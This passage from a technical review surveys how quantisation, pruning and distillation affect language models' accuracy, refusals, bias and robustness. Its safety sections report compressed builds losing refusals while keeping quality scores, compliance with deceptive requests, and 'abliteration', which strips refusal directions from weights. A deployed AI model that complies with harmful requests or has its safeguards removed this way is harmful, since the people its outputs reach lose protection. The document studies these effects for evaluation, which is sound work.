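Some flips are caused not by compression but by restarting a model, changing the software that runs it or processing different numbers of questions together. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who count only the flips beyond this background noise. Dutta and colleagues report raw counts, but they found almost no flips with 8-bit GPTQ, which suggests that the noise was small in their tests.

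Flips were rarer on easier tests. The same 4-bit method flipped 3–6% of answers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and 8–16% on MMLU. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, the 8-bit and 4-bit versions of one method flipped 12–30% of answers. A single changed step can alter the final number, which may explain why so many answers flipped.

Whether flips matter depends on how the model is used. Dutta and colleagues accept that equal accuracy may be enough if a company's task closely resembles the test. To study longer answers, they used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and had GPT-4 grade the replies out of 10. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 7.43 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 afterwards, depending on the method. Some smaller models appeared to improve, but the researchers attribute this to noise in the grading.

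They also read the replies of the 70-billion-parameter model. Its 4-bit version ignored an instruction to open a story with a given sentence, and listed a book from 1954 when asked for books published after 1980. These examples come from about 30 problem cases that the researchers picked out, so they do not show how often such failures occur.

### Builds that kept their quality and refused less

A flipped refusal can do more harm than a flipped quiz answer, because the model can end up helping someone commit a crime. Kadadekar tested whether compressed models that keep their quality also keep refusing. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format (6 baselines and 45 compressed builds), using six models with between 1 and about 7 billion parameters. Kadadekar measured quality by how coherent answers were and how closely they matched reference texts. A build was flagged if its quality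 fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10.

Nine builds met that definition, and their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The other formats in the table are GGUF types. The last column uses a judge model's ratings.

| Format | Builds tested | Builds flagged | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
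| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 6-bit (Q6_K) | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Llama-3.2-1B lost the most, 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. Mistral-7B lost 16 and 12. No quality score reliably predicted these losses. Kadadekar compared every quality measure with every safety measure, 36 pairs in all. In each pair, the two measures rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

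The exact size of the losses is uncertain because the study measured refusals in two ways, with a judge model and by searching for typical refusal phrases, and the results differed by 65 points on one build. By the judge's labels, no GPTQ build changed by more than 51 points, so the 68-point fall must come from a different measure. The same labels show no change above 8.2 points at 3 bits, which would put the flagged 3-bit build below the 10-point threshold. Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that no flagged build changed category.

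The Llama-3.2-1B result also calls for caution because the model's main quality score rose by more than 8 points under AWQ and GPTQ, which is hard to explain by rounding alone. The model may also have stopped refusing some harmless requests, or the builds may have differed in another way, such as how the software formatted the prompts. One independent researcher ran the study, using automated judges, single questions in English and no model above about 7 billion parameters. It is good evidence that refusals can collapse without a drop in quality scores, but weaker evidence of how common such collapses are.

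### Refusals lost and refusals gained

A refusal rate is an average, so it can hide flips just as an accuracy score can. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave the same 100 harmful prompts to six models before and after compression. They reported how many of each model's decisions changed and how many refusals it lost. In the table, refusals gained are the changed decisions minus the refusals lost. This assumes that both figures are shares of all 100 prompts. The pruned versions have the smallest 20% of their weights set to zero.

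| Model | Lost at 4 bits | Gained at 4 bits | Lost with pruning | Gained with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Li and colleagues describe the damage to Llama-3.2-1B at 4 bits as severe, but by this calculation the model refused 11 more prompts than before compression. Mistral-7B refused the same number as before, although 18 of its decisions changed. The refusals lost in compression still matter, because refusing one more harmful request does not undo the harm of answering another.

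The counts are rough because Li and colleagues classed any answer containing one of a few expressions, such as "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous", as a refusal. An answer that explained a crime but warned that it was illegal would count as a refusal, and meaningless text would count as compliance if it contained none of the expressions.

The table also gives weak evidence that pruning can make a model more cautious. With 10% of its weights removed, Gemma-2-2B refused every prompt it had refused before, plus three more. A difference of three prompts could easily be chance, and this method removed the smallest weights without regard to safety. Li and colleagues suggest choosing which weights to remove in a way that preserves refusals, but they did not test this.

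A larger test shows the same cancellation in a different kind of compression. As a language model writes, it keeps intermediate values for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which can also be stored in fewer bits. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports tests on 320 harmful prompts in which only the cache was rounded, not the weights. With a 4-bit cache, Mixtral-8x7B's refusals rose slightly, from 120 (37.5%) to 123 (38.4%), but the model no longer refused 19 of the original 120 prompts and refused 22 others instead. Llama-3.1-8B with a 3-bit cache refused 77% of requests instead of 65%, yet it complied with 12% of those it had previously refused.

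### Unsafe answers and garbled answers

A model that has lost its safeguards writes usable answers to harmful requests. One that has lost its coherence may also fail to refuse, but its answers are useless. Automated tests often count both kinds of answer as compliance.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested two small Qwen3 models on free-form tasks as well as the multiple-choice tests described earlier. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. For the tests of deception and harmful requests, higher figures are worse.

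| Version | Follows explicit instructions | Succeeds on real users' requests | Complies with requests to deceive | Complies with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 83.3% | 66.0% | 42.7% | 14.7% |
| 8 bits | 80.3% | 62.7% | 47.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 77.7% | 62.3% | 45.3% | 11.0% |
| 4 bits, plain rounding | 82.3% | 57.7% | 53.7% | 19.0% |

With 300 answers per version, chance could produce a difference of about 8 points in deception and 6 in compliance with harmful requests. The 11-point rise in deception with plain 4-bit rounding is probably real, while the changes at 8 bits and with AWQ could be chance. The rise in compliance with harmful requests could also be chance, but a second experiment supports it. With a different judge and 426 prompts from the same test, compliance rose from 35.9% to 44.1%. The level of compliance differed widely between the two judges, but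 it rose under both.

The 4-billion model still followed explicit instructions about as well as before, so it had not simply broken down. In the 1.7-billion model, plain 4-bit rounding raised compliance with harmful requests from 56.7% to 77.6%. On the same test, the share of highly repetitive answers, which Agnihotri and colleagues used as a sign of incoherence, rose from 3% to 42%. The smaller model's apparently much worse loss of safety may therefore partly reflect a general breakdown.

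If 77.6% of answers complied and 42% were incoherent, at least 19.6% were both. At most 58% were compliant and coherent, hardly more than before, so most of the apparent loss of safety may have been a loss of coherence. The model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, also fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. With AWQ, which also uses 4 bits, only 7.6% of its answers were incoherent and its programming score fell by 3 points.

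Multiple-choice tests did not show this collapse. The same 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 3 points higher on TruthfulQA after plain 4-bit rounding. In that test, researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to ready-made answers, so the model never has to write a sentence.

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists rated the answers of four versions of Llama-3.1-8B to 1,067 sensitive questions, separating unsafe answers from garbled ones. Rounding to 4 bits with a method called QUIK made almost no difference. Rounding to 2 bits with another method, QuIP#, lowered the share of safe answers from 90.6% to 78.8%. About half of that loss came from unsafe answers, which rose from 7.4% to 13.5%. Most of the rest came from gibberish and repetition, which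 rose from 0.7% to 6.3%.

An automated judge, which agreed with the human raters 92% of the time, rated more versions on the same questions. The table gives the share of answers the judge considered safe.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| 4 bits, QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4 bits, QuIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| 2 bits, QuIP# | 84.3% | 70.1% |
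| 2 bits, AQLM | 89.0% | 77.9% |

QUIK was the best 4-bit method for Llama and the worst for Mistral, so a method's success on one model is weak evidence of how it will work on another. The versions also couldn't be ranked by their number of bits, since for Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was safer than QuIP# at 4 bits.

### Did compression cause the stereotypes?

Refusals survived far heavier compression in another study. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) compared versions of Qwen3.6-27B from 16 bits down to about 1 bit per weight. At every level, the model refused about 98% of plainly worded harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer about 97% of the time on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Its general knowledge declined noticeably only at 1 bit, and Ferrara notes that the 1-bit version is a separate model rather than a further rounding of the same one.

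The open-ended answers looked worse. Ferrara used prompts that invite a stereotype without asking for one. In one, a landlord asks for advice about late-paying tenants who include students and middle-aged people. An independent judge model detected stereotypes in 23.8% of answers from the "4-bit" version, 26.7% from the "2-bit" version and 26.6% from the 1-bit version.

These figures cannot support the claim in the paper's abstract that increased bias is the main side effect of quantisation. Ferrara did not run this test on the uncompressed model, so there is no baseline, and the rate was nearly the same across the compressed versions. In a smaller screen of five other model families, the same judge found stereotypes in 20–30% of answers, and no family's rate changed by more than the margin of error between 8 bits and 2. Since 8-bit rounding usually changes little, the uncompressed models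 probably produced stereotypes at a similar rate.

A second test gives better evidence that heavy compression adds some bias. In CEB, a model continues a piece of text and a judge decides whether the continuation is biased. The share of biased continuations rose from 13.5% for the 4-bit version of the Qwen model to 23.0% for the 2-bit version. With about 960 answers per version, that rise is too large to be chance. A different judge put the shares at 3.5% and 21.9%. This test also lacks results for the uncompressed model, so it doesn't measure the effect of compressing the model to 4 bits.

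Ferrara is more careful in an article about the work, *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), and accepts that more compression does not reliably increase bias. The paper's measurements show that precision labels overstate how much developers have compressed a model, although Ferrara claims in the article that they understate it. The "4-bit" Qwen file averages 5.2 bits per weight, and the "2-bit" file averages 2.8.

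Other researchers have found that compression affects bias, though mostly in small or uneven ways. Ferrara cites Marcuzzi and colleagues, who found across 13 tests that aggressive quantisation slightly increased stereotyping in generated text and reduced toxic language. Rath and Maliakkal found that 3-bit rounding turned 6–21% of previously unbiased BBQ answers into stereotyped ones. Hua and colleagues found that such flips often cancel out in the average, which can hide large changes for particular social groups. A steady BBQ score like the one in Ferrara's study therefore does not rule out changes in individual answers or for particular groups.

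### Reasoning and other languages

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Ferrara found that switching this on roughly halved the rate of stereotypes in the Qwen model (from 7.8% to 3.0% at 1 bit) but made little or no difference to Gemma-4-31B. In the "4-bit" version of Gemma-4-31B, the judge marked 18 of 480 answers as stereotyped both with and without reasoning. This judge is related to the Qwen model and gave much lower figures than the independent judge. On a smaller set of answers, its ratings did not correlate with those of two independent judges, so they are weak evidence about the benefit of reasoning.

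Compression can also affect reasoning. On GSM8K, the Qwen model's accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 96.7% between the 16-bit and 1-bit versions. With plain 4-bit rounding, the 1.7-billion-parameter model in Agnihotri and colleagues' study fell from 13.2% to 5.6% on a similar set of problems. Model size probably explains part of this difference. However, the Qwen result gives only accuracy, and Dutta and colleagues' results on GSM8K show that many individual answers can change while the overall score stays stable.

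Evidence on languages other than English is limited. The rate of stereotypes, as scored by Ferrara's independent judge, rose with compression in Russian, Japanese and Chinese but stayed about the same in English and German. The test had only 320 prompts across all eight languages, and their subjects differed between languages, so the differences in results may not be due to language. Ferrara also cites Al Hakim and colleagues, who found the worst damage to fairness and safety outside English. Testing only in English could therefore miss some of the harm.

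### Why the studies disagree

Ferrara and Kadadekar agree more than their conclusions suggest. Ferrara's "4-bit" and "2-bit" files are GGUF builds, and Kadadekar also found changes of less than 3 points in GGUF builds at 4 bits and above. Kadadekar found the largest losses with AWQ and GPTQ, which Ferrara did not test. They disagree about 2 bits, where Kadadekar found a change of up to 16 points and Ferrara found none.

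The effect of 4-bit compression on refusals can depend heavily on the build. Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate changed by less than 3 points in GGUF but fell by more than 60 with AWQ and GPTQ, all at a nominal 4 bits. Li and colleagues used another 4-bit format and found 5 lost refusals in 100. AWQ does not always have such a large effect. It reduced Llama-3.1-8B's rate of safe answers by less than 4 points in Kharinaev and colleagues' tests, and Agnihotri and colleagues found no significant harm to refusals in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Either very small models are unusually sensitive to these methods or something else was wrong with Kadadekar's builds.

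Larger models withstand compression better, though mainly within a family. At 4 bits, compression changed 21% of the refusal decisions of Llama-3.2-1B but only 6% of those of Llama-3.1-8B. The pattern does not hold across families, as the figure was 5% for Gemma-2-2B and 18% for Mistral-7B. Ferrara's models had 27 and 31 billion parameters, far more than those in the other studies of refusals after weight rounding, which may be why their refusals persisted in 2-bit files.

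The tests also differ in difficulty. A model that refuses 98% of blunt requests before compression probably refuses most of them by a wide margin. The requests to deceive in Agnihotri and colleagues' study were often morally ambiguous, and the model complied with 43% of them even at 16 bits. Many of those decisions were probably close, so a small disturbance could change them.

The evidence for models above 30 billion parameters is reassuring but limited. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the 70-billion Llama 2 flipped 3–8% of its answers at 4 bits, fewer than smaller models did. Ferrara found that Gemma-4-31B refused about 96% of harmful requests in both its "4-bit" and "2-bit" versions. However, an unsuitable method can still damage a large model. One 8-bit method that rounds both weights and activations changed 36% of the 34-billion Yi model's right answers on MMLU. None of these studies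 measured refusals in a model of this size after AWQ or GPTQ, so they don't show whether the worst losses in small models would also occur in large ones.

### What rounding changes inside the model

The most useful explanation treats rounding as random noise and asks how close each decision was before compression. Let m be the margin, meaning how far the model's score for refusing exceeds its score for complying, and let σ be the typical size of the shift that rounding causes. If the shifts follow a bell curve, Ferrara's model gives

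chance that a refusal flips = Φ(−m/σ)

Φ(−x) is the chance that a random number drawn from a bell curve falls more than x standard deviations below the average. Removing one bit doubles the rounding step, which doubles σ. The table compares a close decision with a clear one, on a scale where σ is 1 at 4 bits.

| Bits | Typical shift, σ | Chance of a flip, margin 1 | Chance of a flip, margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
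| 8 | 0.06 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.3% | almost 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 15.9% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 2 | 30.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 40.1% | 15.9% |

This fits much of the evidence. It explains why compressing to 8 bits usually does little harm, why close decisions start to flip at around 4 bits, and why clear ones can hold until 2 or 3 bits. The same noise can turn compliance into refusal, which explains the gains in Li and colleagues' results. Dutta and colleagues' measurements support the central idea, since the answers that changed were mostly those with a small lead.

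Ferrara's explanation fits the results for stereotypes less well. Ferrara argues that refusals have wide margins because developers train models directly to refuse, while the habit of not volunteering stereotypes has narrow margins. If so, stereotypes should increase steadily with compression. They did on CEB, but they hardly increased in the main test under the independent judge. Ferrara did not measure the margins and says the results are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it.

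Safety may depend on a small part of the network that rounding could easily damage. Some evidence for this comes from "abliteration", a deliberate edit that removes the internal directions associated with refusal from a model's weights. In Kharinaev and colleagues' human ratings, abliteration lowered Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe answers from 90.6% to 58.7%, while its average score on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge stayed at 73.9%. A narrow change to the weights can therefore remove much of a model's caution and leave its knowledge of what is safe intact. This does not prove that rounding works the same way, because rounding disturbs all the weights rather than targeting refusal.

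Kadadekar looked for more direct signs in 17 uncompressed, AWQ and GPTQ versions. One test identified the neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Rounding error was 1.39 times as large in these neurons as in the others. This difference appeared in safe and dangerous builds alike, so it does not explain why some builds were flagged.

Compression hardly changed the refusal direction. Its cosine similarity to the original (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) stayed above 0.97 in every compressed version, which means it turned by at most 14 degrees. The size of the turn did not predict which versions lost refusals. However, cosine similarity ignores length. If a harmful prompt moved the model only half as far along the same direction, the similarity would still be 1, but the model might no longer refuse. Kadadekar leaves measuring that distance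 to future work.

Uncertainty about the first word of the answer was no better a guide. Kadadekar found that it did not differ between flagged and unaffected builds. In Li and colleagues' tests, 4-bit rounding made Qwen2.5-7B more uncertain but barely changed Llama-3.2-1B's uncertainty, although the two models lost similar numbers of refusals.

Compressed builds that lost more refusals tended to open their remaining refusals in more varied ways (correlation 0.78). Uncompressed models often refuse with the same few stock phrases, so more varied openings may be a sign that compression has weakened a learned habit. They could equally be a by-product of that weakening, and a correlation cannot distinguish between the two.

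The sample text that AWQ and GPTQ rely on may explain why they did so badly in some builds. If it contains few harmful requests, both methods may do little to protect the weights that refusals depend on. Ferrara makes a similar argument about bias. To test whether the sample text affects refusals, researchers would have to compress the same model with different sample texts and compare the results, which none of these studies did. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models*, instead try to repair a model's safeguards after quantisation.

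## Is a compressed large network better than a small one of the same cost?

At 4 bits, a large language model usually predicts text better than a smaller 16-bit model that takes up the same memory. The advantage is less certain for pruned networks, for mathematical reasoning and for safety. The comparison also depends on whether memory or computation matters more. A model with 14 billion parameters at 4 bits and one with 3.5 billion at 16 bits both take 7 GB, but the larger model needs four times as much computation to process each token and to train on the same text. Only the developer has to account for the training computation, since others can download the finished model.

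### What each explanation predicts

If extra parameters mainly help training find a good solution, a network no longer needs them once training is over. A pruned large network should then beat a small one trained from scratch.

If a smooth function needs many parameters, pruning should reduce robustness even when ordinary accuracy is preserved. The function-counting argument in an earlier section implies that a compressed large network and a small one have the same limit on smoothness if their file sizes are equal, so the large one should have no built-in advantage.

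If features share dimensions, removing whole units makes the features overlap more, and removing half the units doubles their average squared overlap. Zeroing or rounding individual weights leaves the number of dimensions unchanged and should increase the overlap less.

### Pruned networks against small ones trained from scratch

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, tested whether a pruned network benefits from the weights it inherits. They pruned image classifiers and retrained them briefly, then trained networks of the same shape from new random weights. They gave the new networks more passes through the data to make up for their smaller size. The table shows some of the ImageNet results.

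| Network | What pruning removed | Accuracy before pruning | Pruned and retrained | Same shape, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, version A | Whole filters | 73.31% | 72.56% | 73.03% |
| ResNet-34, version B | Whole filters | 73.31% | 72.29% | 72.91% |
| ResNet-50 | 30% of single weights | 76.15% | 76.06% | 75.70% |
| ResNet-50 | 60% of single weights | 76.15% | 76.09% | 74.91% |

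When pruning removed whole filters, keeping the inherited weights did not help, which counts against the idea that a large network finds a better solution that survives pruning. When pruning removed single weights, the pruned network performed better than the same network trained from scratch. This difference fits the prediction from shared dimensions, but Liu and colleagues suggest another reason, that very sparse networks may be hard to train from scratch.

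Later work casts doubt on the result for filters. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) attributes it to the retraining, which lasted 20 passes at a very low learning rate in the ImageNet tests. With 90 passes and a better schedule, pruned networks beat those trained from scratch. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports the same advantage for newer methods that adjust the weights while choosing which to remove. Starting with a large network therefore seems to help if the retraining is good, but the differences are often about a percentage point or less.

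In *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020) varied the number of units while keeping the number of weights fixed. They widened ResNet-18 but deleted random connections before training, so that every sparse version had 11.7 million weights.

| Channels in the first layer | ImageNet accuracy with all connections | Accuracy with 11.7 million weights |
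|---|---|---|
| 64 | 68.03% (11.7 million weights) | 68.03% |
| 128 | 70.22% (45.7 million) | 70.02% |
| 181 | 70.91% (90.7 million) | 70.66% |
| 256 | 71.89% (180.6 million) | 70.53% |

At 181 channels, the sparse network achieved 91% of the gain from widening with 13% of the weights. It never had the other weights, so they cannot have helped it find a good solution. Extra dimensions are a better explanation, although Golubeva and colleagues propose instead that wide sparse networks start out behaving more like infinitely wide ones. Widening stopped helping at about the width where the sparse networks began to fit their training data less well.

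### Train large, then compress

Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) made the best-known case for compressing a large model in *Train Large, Then Compress*. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, with 3 to 24 layers and several widths. Each version trained for 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, so the larger ones processed less text. The researchers then trained each model further on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and compressed it.

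*Speeding up transformer training and inference by increasing model size* (Wallace, 2020) reports that the most accurate model for almost every memory budget was a large, heavily compressed one. Removing many of the deepest model's roughly 200 million parameters did little harm, whereas a 6-layer model deteriorated badly. Rounding errors in the weights were also smaller in deeper models.

Li and colleagues tested whether the large models were easier to compress only because their training was less complete. They took models from different stages of training and rounded their weights to 4 bits. The loss of accuracy depended heavily on a model's size but hardly at all on how long it had trained.

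The advantage of compressing a larger network has limits. Below 4 bits, accuracy fell severely at every size. With only 1% of the training text, the largest models overfitted and did worse than smaller ones even before compression. In the pruning results, size is the number of remaining weights, which leaves out the memory needed to record their positions.

### Four ways to fill 7 GB, and one that barely pays

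The table uses the Chinchilla formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, and assumes that all the models learned from the same text. The last column shows how much extra loss from rounding would bring each larger model level with the 3.5-billion-parameter one.

| Parameters | Bits per weight | Loss from limited size | Rounding loss that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 billion | 16 | 0.231 | – |
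| 7 billion | 8 | 0.182 | 0.049 |
| 14 billion | 4 | 0.143 | 0.088 |
| 18.7 billion | 3 | 0.129 | 0.102 |
| 28 billion | 2 | 0.112 | 0.119 |

Going from 16 to 4 bits gives a margin of 0.088, but going on to 2 bits adds only 0.031. Under the simple rounding scheme described earlier, that second reduction also makes the step between neighbouring values seven times larger, because 4 bits allow the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and 2 bits allow only −1, 0 and 1. At some point, using fewer bits must stop helping. Finzi and colleagues give a typical rounding loss of about 0.1 at 3 bits, which would use up nearly all of the margin in that row.

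Experiments found the turning point in about the same place. *The case for 4-bit precision* reports more than 35,000 tests on models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters. For a fixed total number of bits, average accuracy on four language tasks rose as precision fell from 16 to 4 bits, then dropped at 3. Only the largest BLOOM model did slightly better at 3 bits than at 4, and the largest Pythia and OPT models fell almost to random guessing at 3 bits.

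Those tests mostly used plain rounding without sample text. Shrinking the blocks of weights that share a step size from 1,024 weights to 64 improved accuracy almost as much as adding a whole bit per weight. Giving each block of 64 its own 16-bit step size adds only 0.25 bits per weight, which brings the 14-billion-parameter model to 7.4 GB. With small blocks, GPTQ at 2 bits beat plain rounding at 3, so the turning point depends on the method.

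The best choice also depends on which model sizes are available. A 48 GB chip cannot hold a 175-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, so its owner would do better to run a 66-billion-parameter model at 5 bits than at 4.

Models that take up the same amount of memory can also run at the same speed. When a chip serves one user or a few, it spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, so smaller weights make the model faster. A 3-bit version of a 175-billion-parameter model ran up to 4.46 times as fast as the 16-bit version. On a busy server, the chip uses each weight for many requests at once, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The 14-billion model could then be much slower than the 3.5-billion one because it does more arithmetic.

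### Does longer training make rounding worse?

Most models in those tests learned from far less text per parameter than current ones. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models and found that rounding did more damage to those that had seen more text. They fitted the extra loss as

δ = C × (D^γ₁ / N^γ₂) × e^(−P/γ₃)

D is the number of training tokens and N the number of parameters, as in the Chinchilla formula, and P is the number of bits after rounding. C and the three γs are fitted constants. Because γ₁ and γ₂ are similar, the loss depends roughly on tokens per parameter, and grows exponentially as bits are removed. The proposed reason is that longer training packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more information.

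Extra training can therefore make a rounded model worse. In the Chinchilla formula, a 1% increase in data lowers the loss from limited data by about β%, but it also raises the rounding loss, δ, by about γ₁%. The harm outweighs the benefit once δ exceeds β/γ₁ times the loss from limited data. At 15 trillion tokens, the loss from limited data is about 0.032 with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. If γ₁ were 0.5, more training would make the model worse once δ exceeded 0.023. This is only an illustration, since Kumar and colleagues trust the shape of their rounding formula more than its constants, and they fitted it to models with at most 220 million parameters.

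Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute the role of data. They measured rounding damage at hundreds of points during the training of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, the damage stayed fairly constant over about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end of training.

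The researchers then trained a model with 160 million parameters and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of text, up to 100 billion tokens. The final damage was similar each time. They also repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment. Under the original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, the damage grew with data. Under a schedule that held the rate constant until near the end, the damage grew more slowly or not at all, and the unrounded model sometimes had a lower loss.

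This is good evidence that tokens per parameter are not the main cause. It may also explain an outlier from Finzi and colleagues, whose largest Pythia model failed to quantise properly. It was the only model they took from the very end of training, and they suspect the drop in learning rate caused the failure.

Developers can reduce the damage from rounding by averaging the weights from several training runs or stages. In the OLMo 2 family, rounding degraded the averaged models less than any of the models that went into the average. People who download a finished model can't change its training, and they can't reliably predict from its size or token count how much rounding will degrade it.

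### Below 4 bits

Rounding during training changes the equal-memory comparison, because the network can adapt its weights to the rounding. Kumar and colleagues describe this with an effective number of parameters, N × (1 − e^(−P/γ)), where N is the actual number, P is the bits per parameter and γ is another fitted constant. If γ were 2.5 bits, then for the same memory, 3.5 billion parameters at 16 bits would count as 3.5 billion, 14 billion at 4 bits as 11 billion, and 56 billion at 1 bit as 18 billion. Whatever the value of γ, the effective number for a fixed amount of memory rises as the bits per parameter fall. The 1-bit figure is an extrapolation, since the researchers tested nothing below 3 bits.

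Their own advice to train at 7 to 8 bits is about rounding the weights and all the intermediate values to save computation in training, whereas the calculation above covers only the memory for the finished weights.

Later experiments partly confirm that training moves the turning point below 4 bits. In *ParetoQ* (2025), weights with 2 bits, 3 bits or three possible values gave similar trade-offs between size and accuracy, often better than 4-bit weights did. Weights with two possible values were much less accurate. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that it was best to spend about 90% of the training budget at full precision before rounding began, and that models at 2 bits or below needed more text to reach their best performance.

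The most direct comparison is in *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), which tests three models of about 7.8 GB each: one with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, one with 12 billion at 4 bits and one with 31 billion at 1 bit. The largest did best on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. But 7.8 GB divided among 31 billion parameters is about 2 bits each, so the "1-bit" model must keep some of its contents at higher precision. This also reduces the apparent conflict with *ParetoQ*. The ranking might change with longer training, since the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 150 billion tokens, compared with trillions for current models of that size.

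These results do not apply to models whose weights are rounded after training. *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B Capability, Effective Bit Budget, Storage Compression, and Deployment* (2026) also distinguishes converting an existing model to three-valued weights from training one with such weights from the start, as the developers of BitNet did.

For recent reasoning models, even 4 bits per weight can be too few. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) found that, for a given amount of memory, 4 bits were generally best on tests of knowledge but not on mathematics. On mathematics, 8 bits were best for models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and both 8 and 16 bits were competitive for larger ones. Long chains of reasoning also enlarge the key-value cache, which leaves less memory for the weights.

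### Robustness and safety at equal memory

A compressed large model can predict text better than a small one and still be a worse choice in other ways. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong and colleagues (2024) compressed 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Vicuna models and tested eight properties, including fairness, privacy and resistance to adversarial text. Rounding the weights to 8 bits, which makes a 13-billion model take up about as much memory as a 7-billion one at 16 bits, changed the results little. Rounding to 4 bits also worked well, but rounding to 3 bits or removing half the weights did serious harm. The 7-billion models, trained from scratch, beat the uncompressed 13-billion ones on some properties, including fairness, so the larger models had no advantage there for compression to preserve.

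The results for Agnihotri and colleagues' two Qwen3 models are also mixed. The larger model at 4 bits scored lower on ETHICS than the smaller one at 16 bits. But after plain 4-bit rounding, the larger model complied with 19% or 44% of harmful requests, depending on the judge, against 57% for the smaller one, so it was probably still safer in that respect.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) compared pruned large image classifiers with small ones trained from scratch in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* Pruning a large network during adversarial training preserved its robustness, while small networks adversarially trained from scratch achieved neither good robustness nor high ordinary accuracy. This supports the view that extra parameters help during training and that many can be removed afterwards. The result does not contradict the law of robustness, which limits how smooth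 a network of a given size can be, because both networks could be far less smooth than that limit.

### What a distilled student inherits

Distillation also turns a large network into a small one, but Li and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it can take a lot of computation or reduce accuracy significantly. Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that distillation works better than ordinary training when a teacher already exists or will serve many students, but only up to an amount of computation that grows with the student's size. If a developer must train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is usually better for the same amount of computation.

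Student networks trained by distillation often don't copy their teachers closely. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton and colleagues (2021) found large differences between the predictions of teacher and student, even when the student was big enough to match its teacher exactly. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of training the student to match. A closer match did not always make the student more accurate on new data.

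A smaller language model picks up a larger one's style more easily than its knowledge. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters initially thought the smaller models' answers were nearly as good as ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests found little or no improvement on tasks that the training data barely covered. A model trained this way might likewise copy the wording of common refusals without learning when to refuse an unusual request.

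A student network can inherit robustness from its teacher, but not dependably. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), Micah Goldblum and colleagues found that students distilled on ordinary images alone sometimes inherited much of a robust teacher's resistance to attack. Students distilled with adversarial examples were more robust than networks of the same design that received standard adversarial training.

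Distillation also complicates the equal-memory comparison, because a small model may get some of its quality from a larger one. Qwen, for example, trained its smaller Qwen3 chat models partly on the outputs of larger ones.

### Pruning and rounding together

Combining methods saves more memory, but the damage may exceed the sum of the parts. Bouriel (2026), in *When compression techniques don’t just add up*, measured this in three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using

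I = combined score − pruned score − quantised score + original score

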